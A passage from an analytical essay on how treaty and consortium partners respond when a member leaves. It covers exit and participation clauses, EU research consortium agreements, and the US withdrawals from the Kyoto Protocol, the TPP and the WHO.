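A newcomer can also keep its promise and still add little if the partners asked for little. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Pavlova and de Zeeuw on countries that differ in both costs and benefits. Large agreements were stable only if they included countries that contributed little to reducing pollution, so membership grew much more than the benefit did. Partners who judge a replacement by the number of members could easily mistake this for success.

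Partners can also keep searching to put off an unpleasant negotiation. Suppose there is an even chance that a suitable candidate exists, and a search would find an existing candidate three times in four. The first search has a 37.5 per cent chance of success, just above the threshold of 4/11 (about 36.4 per cent). If it fails, the chance that a suitable candidate exists falls to 20 per cent. A second search would then have only a 15 per cent chance of success, which is below the threshold, so the partners should stop and renegotiate.

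A partner that expects to lose from new terms may want to keep searching for a replacement anyway. The others can test this by proposing the interim agreement with the fifth seat left open. A partner that really wants a replacement loses little by signing, so one that insists on another search and refuses any interim terms is probably avoiding the negotiation. Delay also benefits A, which may keep suggesting candidates if it still has a vote.

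If a second member leaves during the search, the remaining partners should reconsider it, because a search that was worth making when A left may no longer be worth continuing. If B also leaves, new terms are worth 22.5 − t to C, D and E, and recruiting one newcomer is worth 28.5 − h after subtracting the newcomer's entry price of 1.5. With the same costs as before, searching first is now worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 4/7 (about 57 per cent).

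## Writing exit, entry and adjustment clauses in advance

A's gain from leaving depends partly on terms the partners wrote before anyone considered leaving. For example, if renegotiating is difficult, whether A gains anything can depend on how much effort the original agreement requires from the other four after an exit.

### When the text says nothing

If treaty partners write no terms of their own, the defaults in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* apply. These limit when a state may leave and require it to leave the whole treaty, so a member that objects to one chapter cannot drop only that chapter unless the text allows it or the others agree. When a member leaves, the others' old obligations continue, which is A's favourite outcome in the example.

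Article 41 allows some of the parties to modify a treaty among themselves if the treaty provides for such a change. If the treaty does not provide for it, they may still make the change as long as the treaty does not forbid it and the change does not affect the other parties' rights or duties or defeat the treaty's purpose. B, C and D could use this article to share equipment, but they could hardly use it to cut the effort they owe E.

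Amendments that only some members accept also complicate recruitment. Unless a state that joins later says otherwise, it is bound by the new text, but the old text governs its dealings with any member that refused the change. If E had refused, F would be bound by the old text in its dealings with E and by the new text in its dealings with the members that accepted it.

### Terms for leaving

According to *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005), drafting guides from the United Nations and other bodies contain six types of exit clause. Some treaties let a member leave at any time, some bar withdrawal for a number of years, and some allow it only at fixed intervals. The most common clause requires advance notice.

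A year's notice keeps A at 13.5 for another year and gives the partners time to find F. If F is ready to join on the day A leaves, the group never shrinks to four members, at which point B would gain by leaving too. But A then gets 25.5 from its first day outside, so a notice period long enough to find a replacement can also make leaving more attractive.

Fixed exit dates can also reward a member for leaving first. Suppose members can leave only once every five years. If A leaves on one of these dates before the others have decided, B cannot follow for five years. A gains 4 a year until then, or 20 in all, and loses 2 a year after B leaves. If the agreement has nine years left when A leaves, A's net gain is 12. The partners could remove this advantage by letting any exit open a short period in which others may also leave, though B might then leave too.

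An exit fee has to match everything A expects to gain by leaving. If A would gain 4 a year for five years, a single payment would have to be 20, which is more than A earns in a year as a member. Collecting it may be impossible, since Helfer notes that few treaties outside trade have credible monetary penalties. A deposit is easier to enforce because the partners already hold the money. They can return it in stages, since a member that leaves late has fewer years in which to profit.

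Charging everyone the same fee can backfire because it keeps B in the coalition after A leaves. The partners can avoid this by charging only the first member to leave. B is then free to follow A, so A can expect 11.5 minus the fee from leaving, and a farsighted A will stay. If A leaves anyway, C, D and E end up with 7.5 each, instead of the 10 each they would have had under a fee that also kept B in.

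Fees and deposits also raise the payment a party will want for joining. If F thinks it has a one-in-four chance of forfeiting a deposit of 8, it will want another 2.

Continuing duties matter most when a member can leave with something valuable. If the firm that pays 7 a year for a database worth 10 a year could leave with a copy worth 6 a year, it would be 3 a year better off outside. A duty to delete the copy removes that gain, provided somebody can check that the firm has deleted it. A duty of confidentiality also makes it safer for newcomers to share secrets, because their partners may not disclose them after leaving. This duty can therefore lower the entry price, which a fee cannot do.

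### Whether easy exit invites exit

One objection to generous exit terms is that states may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Helfer accepts this risk and adds that partners who fear it will invest less in making the agreement work.

He also gives the counterargument that easy exit attracts members that would otherwise stay out and lets them accept deeper commitments. Suppose membership is equally likely to be worth 3 or minus 5 a year, and a party learns which after one year. A party that must stay for ten years expects to lose 10 and will refuse to join, but one that can leave after the first year expects to gain 12.5. On the related question of duration, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found in a sample of treaties that states facing more uncertainty about how the gains would be divided were more likely to limit an agreement's term and plan to renegotiate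 it.

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. States had left only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, or 3.5 per cent. Exit clauses are very common, so these figures are evidence against the idea that members rush to use them. But Helfer excluded treaties without an exit clause, so his count cannot be used to test whether such clauses make withdrawal more likely. He also did not measure how many states joined because they could leave. The arguments that exit clauses encourage states to leave and that they encourage states to join both rest more on reasoning than on tests.

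Forbidding exit is not a reliable alternative to an exit clause. The World Health Organization's constitution had no such clause, but the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left anyway and later rejoined. The organisation treated their departure as a temporary absence.

Leaving can also harm a state when the treaty text imposes no charge for it. Averell Schmidt finds that, in the seven years after a withdrawal, the other members of a treaty ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the state that left. The option to leave may also improve behaviour inside the group. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, ran an experiment on contributions to a shared fund and found that voluntary participation helped because members could threaten to leave free-riders behind. A one-shot game among strangers is weak evidence about treaties, but it suggests that banning exit would remove a useful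 threat.

### Minimum participation rules

A minimum participation rule deters members from leaving by changing what they can expect from the others if they do. In the full six-party agreement, each member gets 18 and could get 25.5 by leaving. If the agreement binds its members only while all six belong, a member who leaves gets 5.5 instead.

By default, a treaty stays in force even if withdrawals take it below the threshold for entry into force. If the partners want their obligations to lapse at that point, they would have to write that into the treaty.

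Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why countries that want to free-ride would agree to a minimum participation rule. They modelled treaty-making as a three-stage game that determines both the threshold and the number of signatories. In equilibrium, a binding threshold sustains a coalition of some of the countries, and even countries that do not intend to sign may support it. In the six-party example, three parties join when there is no threshold, and each outsider gets 11.5. A threshold of four holds because each member gets 10 and would get 5.5 if the agreement lapsed. With four members, each outsider gets 17.5, so outsiders benefit too.

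McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested minimum membership thresholds on 72 people in fixed groups of six over 20 rounds. Each round, the group voted on the minimum, and the most popular number won. Each person then chose whether to join, and could see how many others had joined or refused. If enough people joined, members had to contribute. Otherwise, nobody contributed.

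Without an agreement, everyone got 10. A contribution cost the giver 10 and, in the sessions with identical payoffs, paid 4.5 to each of the six people. If everyone contributed, each got 27. In some sessions, contributions after the third were worth nothing, so the best agreement had three members, who got 13.5 each, while the three outsiders got 23.5 each.

When the best agreement included everyone, the groups chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six people joined in 82 of those. Agreements of any size formed in 85 per cent of rounds, and groups earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum. McEvoy and colleagues compare this with 22 to 60.5 per cent in three similar experiments without such a vote.

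The rule did much worse when three members were enough for an agreement. Groups chose that threshold in 59 rounds, and agreements formed in only 47.5 per cent of them. In 18 of the 31 failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for the threshold. With identical payoffs, the blocker gave up 3.5 and stopped three outsiders from getting 23.5 each. McEvoy and colleagues attribute the blocking to aversion to inequality.

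Other experiments also support requiring full participation. Anke Gerber and her co-authors compared a unanimity rule, a rule requiring only some to join, and a rule that fell back on partial participation if unanimity failed. The weaker requirements did not produce more agreements than unanimity, which was the most effective rule. McEvoy and three co-authors (2008) found that contributions fell when members could cheat and had to pay for enforcement, but rose significantly when everyone had to join.

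These experiments are about joining, and a group that missed its threshold could not sign a smaller agreement in the same round. Real partners can sign one after a member leaves, and this is their most tempting response. Suppose A leaves the six-party agreement, everyone's obligations lapse, and the other five eventually sign a new agreement at 13.5 each. A gets 5.5 a year during the gap and 25.5 a year afterwards. Over ten years, A is worse off for leaving only if the gap lasts longer than three years and nine months. The rule is therefore weakest for small groups that can redraft quickly.

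A threshold of six also lets any member end the whole agreement by leaving, and so demand concessions for staying. With a threshold of five, the agreement would survive the first exit, but the first member to leave would still get 25.5, so the rule would deter only a second exit.

### Rescaling, amendment and length

The partners can avoid some renegotiation by writing the adjustment into the agreement. In the example, the clause could set each member's effort equal to the number of members. The four remaining members would then move to their new optimal effort on the day A left, without bargaining. This reduces both A's gain from leaving and B's gain from following.

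An adjustment clause meant to hold a coalition together can drive out more members if it divides a leaver's share of a fixed cost among those who remain. Suppose five partners pay 20 each for a secretariat that costs 100. If one leaves and the clause divides the same bill among the other four, each pays 25. A partner that values membership at 22 will then leave too, and the remaining three will owe more than 33 each. If the clause instead cuts the budget to 80 after the first departure, the four remaining partners still pay 20 each, but the secretariat must do less.

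The partners can let a majority amend the agreement in response to changes that no formula anticipates. E can then no longer demand up to 1.5 for its signature. But B, C and D could also vote to raise E's effort from 4 to 6, in which case each would gain 2 and E would lose 8. E could protect itself by leaving, which would give it 11.5 if the other three stayed together. Majority amendment is therefore easier to accept when exit is easy. The partners could also let a majority cut effort but require unanimity to redistribute it.

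The length of an agreement also affects how much its members invest. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models countries that pollute and invest in green technology. A country that has invested can cut its emissions cheaply, so its partners will ask it for larger cuts at the next negotiation. Because it expects this, it invests too little beforehand. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a long agreement reduces it by postponing the next negotiation.

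Battaglini and Harstad find that writing investments into the treaty solves the hold-up problem, but most countries then prefer to free-ride. Participation can be much higher when the treaty leaves investments out, because only large coalitions then commit to long agreements. If a country stays out, the others sign a short agreement, invest less and negotiate again soon, so the outsider gets less from their efforts, and for less time.

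In the six-party example, suppose A leaves the full agreement and the other five sign for one year only. If fear of the next talks keeps their effort below 3.5 each, A gets less than the 18 it had as a member. The partners could create the same threat in advance by writing a long agreement whose term shortens automatically when someone leaves. The threat works only if they would actually rather wait for A than sign a long agreement without it. It also relies on the underinvestment that long agreements are meant to prevent, so a group that expected to lose a member anyway would do better with a term that stays long.

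### Terms for filling the seat

The membership rules compared earlier mostly concerned whether existing members must consent to a newcomer. The agreement could instead use accession by standard, which lets any party that meets published criteria join. This keeps out candidates that contribute nothing and stops B from demanding a payment for approving F. But the partners also lose the power to refuse a qualified candidate that worries a member for some other reason, such as being its main competitor. They could keep some of that power by admitting qualified candidates unless a majority objects within a month.

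Step-in rights allow the partners, or someone they choose, to take over the leaver's work using its equipment, data or licences. Suppose such a right cuts the cost of recruiting and training F from 4 to 1. If talks cost 1, searching before renegotiating is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 9 per cent, compared with 36 per cent without the right.

Step-in rights make A easier to replace, so they are safer in a club that can shut out a member that leaves. They may also deter a candidate whose main asset is its equipment or know-how, so the partners will usually have to limit these rights to what the unfinished work requires.

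### A research consortium's contract

European Union research grants show how these clauses fit together. Each project has a grant agreement with the EU funder, and most must also have a consortium agreement among the partners. Many use DESCA, a model text written by research organisations, which BayFOR's *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026) calls the de facto standard. The details below follow version 2.0, DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024). Partners can change the model, and version 2.1, released in March 2026, revised how partners reallocate the budget at the end of a project, among other things.

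If a laboratory leaves halfway through a project, the other partners must, under the grant agreement, make sure someone finishes its tasks without any increase in the grant. They can divide the work among themselves or bring in a new partner, but either choice needs an amendment that the funder accepts.

The consortium's general assembly, where every partner has a vote, decides on withdrawals, new members and proposed changes to tasks and budgets. Under DESCA, its decisions need two thirds of the votes cast. A partner can veto a decision that would severely harm its own interests, but a partner that has asked to leave cannot veto decisions about its departure, so it can't use a veto to prolong the talks. A newcomer joins by signing a short accession document with the project's coordinator, so the other partners don't have to sign the whole contract again.

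The departing partner keeps only the money for work that the funder has accepted. If the laboratory had a budget of 300,000 euros and had received 200,000, but the funder had accepted only 140,000 euros' worth of work, it would return 60,000. That would leave 160,000 of its budget for whoever finishes the work. A partner that the assembly has declared in default must also pay the others' reasonable extra costs of doing its tasks, up to a cap.

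Under DESCA, a defaulting partner also loses its rights to use the others' results, but one that leaves with the others' consent keeps access to results produced before it left, if it asks in time. Both must keep granting access to their own knowledge as if they had stayed, and both remain bound by confidentiality. The NCCSI project's *Consortium Agreement* (2021), built on an older DESCA text, makes the same distinction between defaulting and non-defaulting leavers.

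This continuing access works as a limited step-in right. Under the agreement for ECLIPSE (2024), another project that used the model, access counts as needed for project work if a partner's tasks would otherwise be impossible, significantly delayed or much more expensive. A replacement could therefore use the departing laboratory's software to finish a task that depended on it, but could not claim access to all of the laboratory's knowledge.

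These terms make it easier to replace a member but do little to reward leaving, because the partners can withhold most of what a departing member would want. A laboratory that leaves loses its remaining budget whether or not anyone replaces it. It keeps more if it leaves with the partners' consent than if it defaults, so it has a reason to negotiate its departure early.

The form of the grant can still affect whom the partners choose. ECLIPSE has a lump-sum grant, which assigns each partner a fixed amount for each work package, and the EU pays for completed packages. If the laboratory abandons a joint package, partners that have finished their own share may also go unpaid. When little work is left, finishing it themselves is probably better than spending months recruiting a newcomer.

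## What happened when states left treaties

When the United States left the Kyoto Protocol, the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the World Health Organization (WHO), the remaining partners had no country of similar size to replace it, whereas a research consortium can usually find another laboratory. They had to work out how much of each agreement they could keep and what they would concede to one another to keep it.

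### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 committed developed countries to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The European Union was to cut its emissions by 8 per cent, the United States by 7 and Japan by 6, while Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels. A country that emitted less than its target allowed could sell the difference as permits. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and withdrew in March 2001.

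The United States was the largest emitter in the group, so its partners lost a large share of the planned cuts. They also lost the country likely to buy the most permits. No newcomer could take over either role, because the other developed countries already had targets and developing countries had accepted none. The partners could abandon the treaty or try to bring it into force without the United States.

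The Kyoto Protocol could come into force only if at least 55 countries ratified it, including developed countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, which had a share of about 36 per cent, the others had only about 9 percentage points to spare. Russia, with 17.4 per cent, could therefore block the treaty alone. Japan, with about 8.5 per cent, could not, but it could if either Canada or Australia also stayed out. The threshold did not deter the United States from leaving, and afterwards it mainly helped the partners whose ratification the treaty still needed.

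These countries demanded and won huge concessions, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *RESCUED or DOOMED*. The European Union had rejected a similar deal at The Hague in November 2000, while the United States was still taking part, but accepted one at Bonn in July 2001. Belgium's environment minister, Olivier Deleuze, said, "An existing deal is better than no deal." The EU's views on the environment had probably not changed much in eight months, but its alternative to a deal had become worse.

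The main concession concerned carbon sinks, the forests and farmland that absorb carbon dioxide. The more absorption a country could count towards its target, the less it had to cut. edie's *Bonn delegates reach agreement on Kyoto Protocol* reported that the Bonn deal let countries count sinks despite evidence that they store carbon unreliably, and left out the legally binding penalties that Japan and Russia had opposed. Four months later, at Marrakesh, Japan, Canada, Australia and Russia used their combined veto to get more. EcoEquity's *After Marrakech* (2002), a commentary by climate campaigners, describes further concessions on sinks and on access to permit trading. This is the holdout problem from the four-partner example, made harder because the first concessions did not settle the matter.

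After the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the remaining partners agreed on the new rules within eight months. However, Russia did not ratify the treaty until November 2004, and it came into force in February 2005, almost four years after the American withdrawal.

In *Climate Politics From Kyoto to Bonn*, Böhringer (2001) estimated that the American withdrawal and the Bonn concessions together would probably reduce the Kyoto Protocol's effect on emissions to zero. In the published version (2002), which used a large simulation model of the economy, Böhringer also found that global emissions would have fallen substantially if the United States had complied under the Bonn rules. The concessions therefore eliminated the treaty's effect only in combination with the loss of its largest member.

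Permit trading explains how this could happen. Russian and Ukrainian emissions had fallen far below their 1990 levels when their economies shrank, so both countries had large surpluses of permits to sell without cutting emissions. After the United States withdrew and the allowances for sinks were raised, the remaining buyers needed fewer permits and could cover much of their need from this surplus. *Estimates of the costs of Kyoto-Marrakesh versus the McKibbin-Wilcoxen blueprint* cites predictions that permits would cost between 14 and 85 per cent less than under the original agreement. Part of this range may reflect different assumptions about whether Russia would hold back permits to keep the price up.

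These price changes also affect how much countries spend on cleaner technology. In *Economic consequences of the US withdrawal from the Kyoto/Bonn Protocol*, Buchner, Carraro and Cersosimo (2002) argue that technical change and the permit market have the most influence on the cost of cutting emissions. Cheap permits make today's targets easier to meet, but they give firms less reason to develop technology that would make later cuts cheaper. A model that holds technology fixed leaves out this effect.

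After the exit, Russia lost the best potential customer for its permits, which lowered their value, but it gained a veto over the treaty. In the wage-bargaining models, a partner whose contribution is worth less after an exit has to settle for less, but Russia got more because the rules required its signature regardless of what its permits were worth.

The concessions did not secure lasting participation. By the time governments met in Durban in December 2011 to agree on a second round of targets, Canada had decided to withdraw, and Russia and Japan had refused to take on new ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) lists the European Union, Switzerland, Norway and several Eastern European countries among those that would continue. Three of the four countries that had bargained together at Marrakesh had dropped out of the binding part of the agreement after one period. This apparent unravelling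 took ten years, and the American exit was only one of several possible causes. Developing countries still had no targets, although their emissions had grown a lot in the meantime.

### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

The United States would have given exporters in the other eleven Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) countries better terms for selling in its market. Unlike the benefits of a stable climate, this kind of access can be withheld from countries outside the agreement. By leaving, the United States therefore gave up better access to its partners' markets and could not free ride on the agreement. It left after a change of president, and the other eleven had no similar reason to leave.

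After the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the other eleven countries could not bring the signed agreement into force. It required ratification by at least six countries with 85 per cent of the twelve members' combined GDP. According to MITI, Malaysia's trade ministry, the United States alone had 60 per cent, so the others had only 40 per cent. They had to sign a new agreement, wait for the United States to change its mind or give up. The remaining partners in the Kyoto Protocol could still meet its threshold without the United States if nearly all of them ratified.

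Ministers from the eleven remaining members of the Trans-Pacific Partnership met in Hanoi on 21 May 2017, four months after the United States withdrew. They signed a new agreement, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), in Santiago on 8 March 2018. It came into force on 30 December 2018, less than two years after the US withdrawal.

The new text, as the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore reproduces it, requires ratification by six signatories or half of them, whichever is smaller. With eleven signatories, any six were enough, regardless of size. Up to five countries could have stayed out without stopping the others, whereas the old rule would also have given Japan a veto. After losing their largest emitter, Kyoto's partners kept a threshold based on emissions, which made the next largest emitter indispensable. Partners who can rewrite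 such a rule after an exit should probably do so before discussing anything else.

The eleven also kept the rest of the renegotiation narrow. They incorporated most of the original text by reference and suspended a short list of provisions. The Asian Trade Centre's *From 11 to 12 Again?* counts 20 suspensions, while New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) counts 22. The United States had pressed for many of these provisions, so the partners could suspend them without taking much from each other.

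For example, New Zealand no longer had to change the procedures of Pharmac, its public drug-buying agency. MFAT had expected those changes to cost 4.5 million dollars at first and 2.2 million a year afterwards, mainly for the benefit of drug companies. *CPTPP suspensions explained*, from Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, describes more modest suspensions, such as that of a process for reconsidering decisions by telecommunications regulators. The members also gave themselves two more years to resume talks on government purchasing.

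The eleven remaining countries mostly left the market access terms alone, as the Asian Trade Centre explains. Each had opened parts of its economy partly to get into the American market, and many wanted to take back some of what they had offered. But if one country had withdrawn an offer on dairy products or cars, another would have had a reason to withdraw something in return, and negotiating a new balance might have taken years. To reach an agreement quickly, they kept terms that no longer suited everyone.

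It also left the United States able to return fairly easily if it accepted its old terms. But every member must agree before a suspended provision takes effect again. If the United States wanted those provisions back, each partner could ask for something in exchange, and each new member is another country that can refuse.

The US exit still reduced the agreement's expected addition to global income by 70 per cent, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council, which cites a Peterson Institute for International Economics estimate that the smaller agreement would add 147 billion dollars. The two figures imply that the original would have added about 490 billion. Part of the difference is income the United States would have gained, so the remaining partners' loss was smaller than 70 per cent suggests. They continued because they could still expect to gain about 1 per cent of GDP.

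The United Kingdom, which was looking for new trading partners after leaving the European Union, applied to join in February 2021, signed its accession treaty in July 2023 and became the twelfth member in December 2024. This restored the original number of members but did not make up for the loss of the American market, because the British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one and cannot offer exporters nearly as much. The partners also had no deadline for filling the seat. The original agreement had allowed for new members, so Britain could have applied even if the United States had stayed.

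A newcomer can reasonably be called a replacement if it could join only because the earlier member had left, or if it restores something the partners had lost. Britain could have joined anyway, and its accession restored little of what the partners had lost, so it is better described as enlargement. The same applies to China and Taiwan, which both applied in September 2021, although China's economy is large enough that its accession would restore a market comparable in size to the one lost. But China would join on very different political terms, and all existing members would have to consent.

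### The World Health Organization

The United States supplied WHO mainly with money, nearly a fifth of the budget according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. This money was concentrated in a few programmes. It paid for about half of WHO's work on tuberculosis, three quarters of its work on HIV and sexually transmitted diseases, and just over a third of its emergency work in 2024 and 2025.

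Money is normally the easiest contribution to replace, and the other members of the World Health Organization also had time to prepare for the United States' withdrawal. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it paid what it owed for the year. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. His first administration had also announced a withdrawal, but the United States reversed it before it took effect, so the other members had some reason to hope for another reversal.

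WHO received less than it should have during the year's notice, because the United States froze much of its foreign aid and stopped paying its dues. By February 2026 the United States owed about 260 million dollars for 2024 and 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). It was supposed to pay what it owed as a condition of leaving, but WHO had no way to collect the money.

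WHO was about 600 million dollars short by the end of 2025. Its members cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about 20 per cent, and WHO eliminated 1,241 posts. The budget cut works like the clause that shrinks a shared secretariat's budget when a contributor leaves.

In May 2025 WHO's members also approved a 20 per cent rise in membership dues, as part of a plan for dues to eventually cover half of the budget. They had adopted the plan in 2022, so the American exit may have made the rise more urgent but did not cause it. In February 2026 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged them to continue with the plan, because dues are more predictable than voluntary donations from a few large donors.

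Other donors replaced only a small part of the money the United States had given the WHO. China promised an additional 500 million dollars between 2025 and 2030, and Switzerland promised 80 million between 2025 and 2028. Together, these pledges average between 100 and 120 million a year. The United States had owed about 130 million a year in dues alone, and its voluntary donations were larger. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reported in June that China was now the largest payer of dues, but its voluntary donations had remained low in 2025. Germany and the United Kingdom, which might have helped fill the gap, widened it by reducing their own health and humanitarian aid.

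Tedros told members in May 2026 that he expected WHO to have 90 per cent of its base budget for the two years. He admitted that the last 10 per cent would be hard to raise. The budget is about a fifth smaller than the one WHO had planned, so the expected funding is roughly 72 per cent of the original plan. Swissinfo put the shortfall after the job cuts at 1.05 billion dollars, down from an initial estimate of 1.79 billion.

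So far, the WHO has shown little sign of breaking up, although Argentina has also given notice and Israel called for the members to rethink the organization's purpose. The other members adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, during the American notice period. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that they might not have been able to agree on one if the United States had taken part in the negotiations. This is plausible, because a country that leaves has often wanted something different from the rest for years, but it is impossible to check. The treaty will also bind fewer countries than if the United States had signed it.

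### How the responses compare with the predictions

| | Kyoto Protocol | Trans-Pacific Partnership | World Health Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Only with weaker rules | Market access terms kept | Membership rules and most programmes kept |
| Renegotiate | Two rounds of concessions in 2001 | New entry rule, 20 or 22 suspensions | Smaller budget, higher dues |
| Replace | No candidate | Britain joined in 2024, with a much smaller market | Some money from China and Switzerland |
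| Unravel | Canada, Japan and Russia left the binding targets by 2011 | No | Argentina gave notice |
| Time to a working arrangement | Almost 4 years | 23 months | Within the notice year, with further cuts after it |

All three groups renegotiated rather than dissolve their agreements, which fits the argument that partners rarely carry out a threat to give up something they still value. The six-party example predicts renegotiation, but only a small adjustment, with each member's effort falling from 6 to 5. The TPP's partners came close to that, but Kyoto's partners ended up with almost no effort, at least in Böhringer's estimate.

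The difference has more to do with the rules than with the size of the member that left. The example assumes that the remaining partners choose what is best for the group. Russia and Japan, however, could demand weaker obligations in return for ratifying, and they got them. Each concession reduced what the group would achieve. In WHO, the budget did not require any single country's signature, and the dispute was about money, which members could divide without changing the organisation's purpose.

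The cases also support the prediction that a group holds together more easily when outsiders cannot share its benefits. Each of the TPP's eleven remaining members had a reason to stay, because it would have lost access to the others' markets by leaving. Canada could leave Kyoto and still benefit from European emission cuts. WHO falls in between, because a country that leaves still benefits when others contain an epidemic but loses its vote and some access to information and expertise.

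Replacement was rare, as one would expect when the largest member leaves. WHO is a surprising case because money should be easy to replace, yet most of the adjustment came from spending less rather than from other rich countries covering the gap. Each potential donor would have benefited from the others' contributions without paying, just as each of B, C, D and E would have preferred the other three to pay F.

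### Three exits by one country

The same country, the world's largest economy, left in all three cases. Losing a member like Portugal would be a much smaller problem for an organisation, and many more countries could take its place. These cases therefore make replacement look harder, and withdrawal more damaging, than they usually are.

These cases also make it look easier for an agreement to survive a member's exit. People still discuss these agreements because they, or their successors, lasted. A treaty that collapses quietly after a member leaves attracts less attention, and people are unlikely to choose it as an example. Two of the three exits also happened before the agreement was in force. Partners at that stage have no budget, staff or routines to protect, and they can still rewrite the text fairly freely.

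The cases also cannot show what would have happened if no member had withdrawn. WHO's other donors were cutting aid at the same time, and Japan might have demanded concessions at Bonn even with the United States present. The three cases differ from each other in at least three ways, so several explanations would fit.

Studying only completed exits also leaves out members that threatened to leave and stayed. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. It won lower costs and withdrew its notice before the waiting period ended. The same year, President Trump threatened to leave NATO, and other members moved faster towards the defence spending they had promised in 2014. In both cases the partners made concessions and the United States stayed, so neither case appears in a list of withdrawals. Someone who studied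 only completed exits would conclude that early concessions never work.

### How often states leave and whether others follow

Larger counts avoid some of these problems. Helfer's figures give about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. A later count from the United Nations' collection of treaties gives a lower rate. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified 2,579 multilateral treaties 74,255 times and left unilaterally 572 times, or about once for every 130 ratifications. The two counts cover different periods and define exit differently, but both show that states rarely leave.

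Withdrawals from international organisations are also uncommon, at three or four a year across all countries since 1914, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no upward trend. Withdrawals tend to cluster in periods of upheaval, such as the years before the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. A cluster can also come from one country leaving several organisations, as Canada did when it left three in the early 2010s to save money.

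Unravelling requires different countries to leave the same organisation, which seldom happens. The main exception is after a powerful member leaves. The United Kingdom left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight other countries followed over the next five years: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. Each departure left fewer countries to pay for the organisation, so some may have left because earlier exits had made membership less valuable, as B does after A leaves in the six-party example. But the nine may instead have shared a low opinion of the organisation, and Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge that clusters can arise in this way. The order of departures alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

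Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. They compared the risk of death in the year after a withdrawal with the risk in other years, allowing for differences in region, purpose and size. On average, neither a single withdrawal nor the departure of a larger share of members made a clear difference to the risk.

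Which member left mattered more. After a founding member withdrew, the organisation was about five times as likely to die in the following year. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1.4 to 20 times, because deaths are rare and the data contain only 74 withdrawals by founders. Founders may matter because other members look to them for the organisation's purpose. Founders may also be the first to notice when the organisation has lost its purpose.

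By contrast, organisations were more likely to survive after economically powerful members withdrew. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the shock leads to reform, that the remaining members agree more easily or that the powerful member later returns. These explanations are possible, but the result is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimated reduction in risk is almost total, which is typical of this kind of model when no organisation in the group died in the year concerned. About 0.7 per cent of organisations die in any given year, and the data contain 100 withdrawals by powerful members. Even if these exits had no effect, one would expect fewer than one death in the following year, with about an even chance of none. Tests over longer periods gave mostly similar results, which supports the finding somewhat.

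The two findings suggest different outcomes for WHO, because the United States was both a founder and its most powerful member. The statistics give the remaining members no reason to expect WHO to collapse, but little reassurance that it will survive.

### Making concessions to a leaver

The terms the remaining partners offer a leaver can influence whether others follow. The dilemma Walter describes hardly arises when refusing and conceding are both low-risk. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling, and the commission let it stay as an observer and keep cooperating on funding and research. Few other members wanted to hunt whales, so few would have wanted the same deal.

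Brexit put much more at risk on both sides. After British voters chose to leave the European Union in 2016, politicians in several other countries immediately demanded their own referendums. The 27 remaining members also stood to lose trade. Walter cites an estimate that an exit without close trade ties would put more than 10 per cent of Ireland's GDP at risk, but less than 0.5 per cent of Bulgaria's. Ireland therefore had far more reason than Bulgaria to want a generous deal, while governments facing strong anti-EU parties at home had more reason to want a harsh one.

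Walter used surveys of about 60,000 people in the remaining countries, taken during the Brexit negotiations. She found evidence of contagion, with the appeal of leaving rising and falling according to how well the British seemed to be doing. Jurado, León and Walter (2022), in *Brexit Dilemmas*, argue that voters' views on compromise also depend on the issue. Voters generally want their government to refuse demands on issues where one side can gain only at the other's expense, such as the size of Britain's final payment, but accept more compromise where both sides benefit from cooperating. A government can therefore be firm about the payment and flexible about police cooperation without contradicting its voters.

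The final agreement left Britain with much less access to the European market than it had as a member. No other member has left since, and public support for European integration rose in other member states after the referendum, as one would expect if Britain's losses deterred others. But voters had also watched years of political turmoil in London, which might have put them off leaving even if the EU had offered Britain generous terms. *Brexit Domino?* describes another case of limited contagion, the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. It did not produce strong popular pressure to leave in other countries, even though the remaining members could hardly exclude the United States from the benefits of a more stable climate.

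The EU has been more generous to members whose consent it needed. Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and the treaty could not take effect until every member ratified it. The other governments gave Denmark exemptions on the currency and defence, and Danish voters approved the treaty the following year. Russia and Japan were in much the same position at Bonn, and they also received concessions to stay. Britain had no such veto in 2016, because its membership would end after the notice period whether or not the others offered it anything.

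## What happened when parties left governments and firms left alliances

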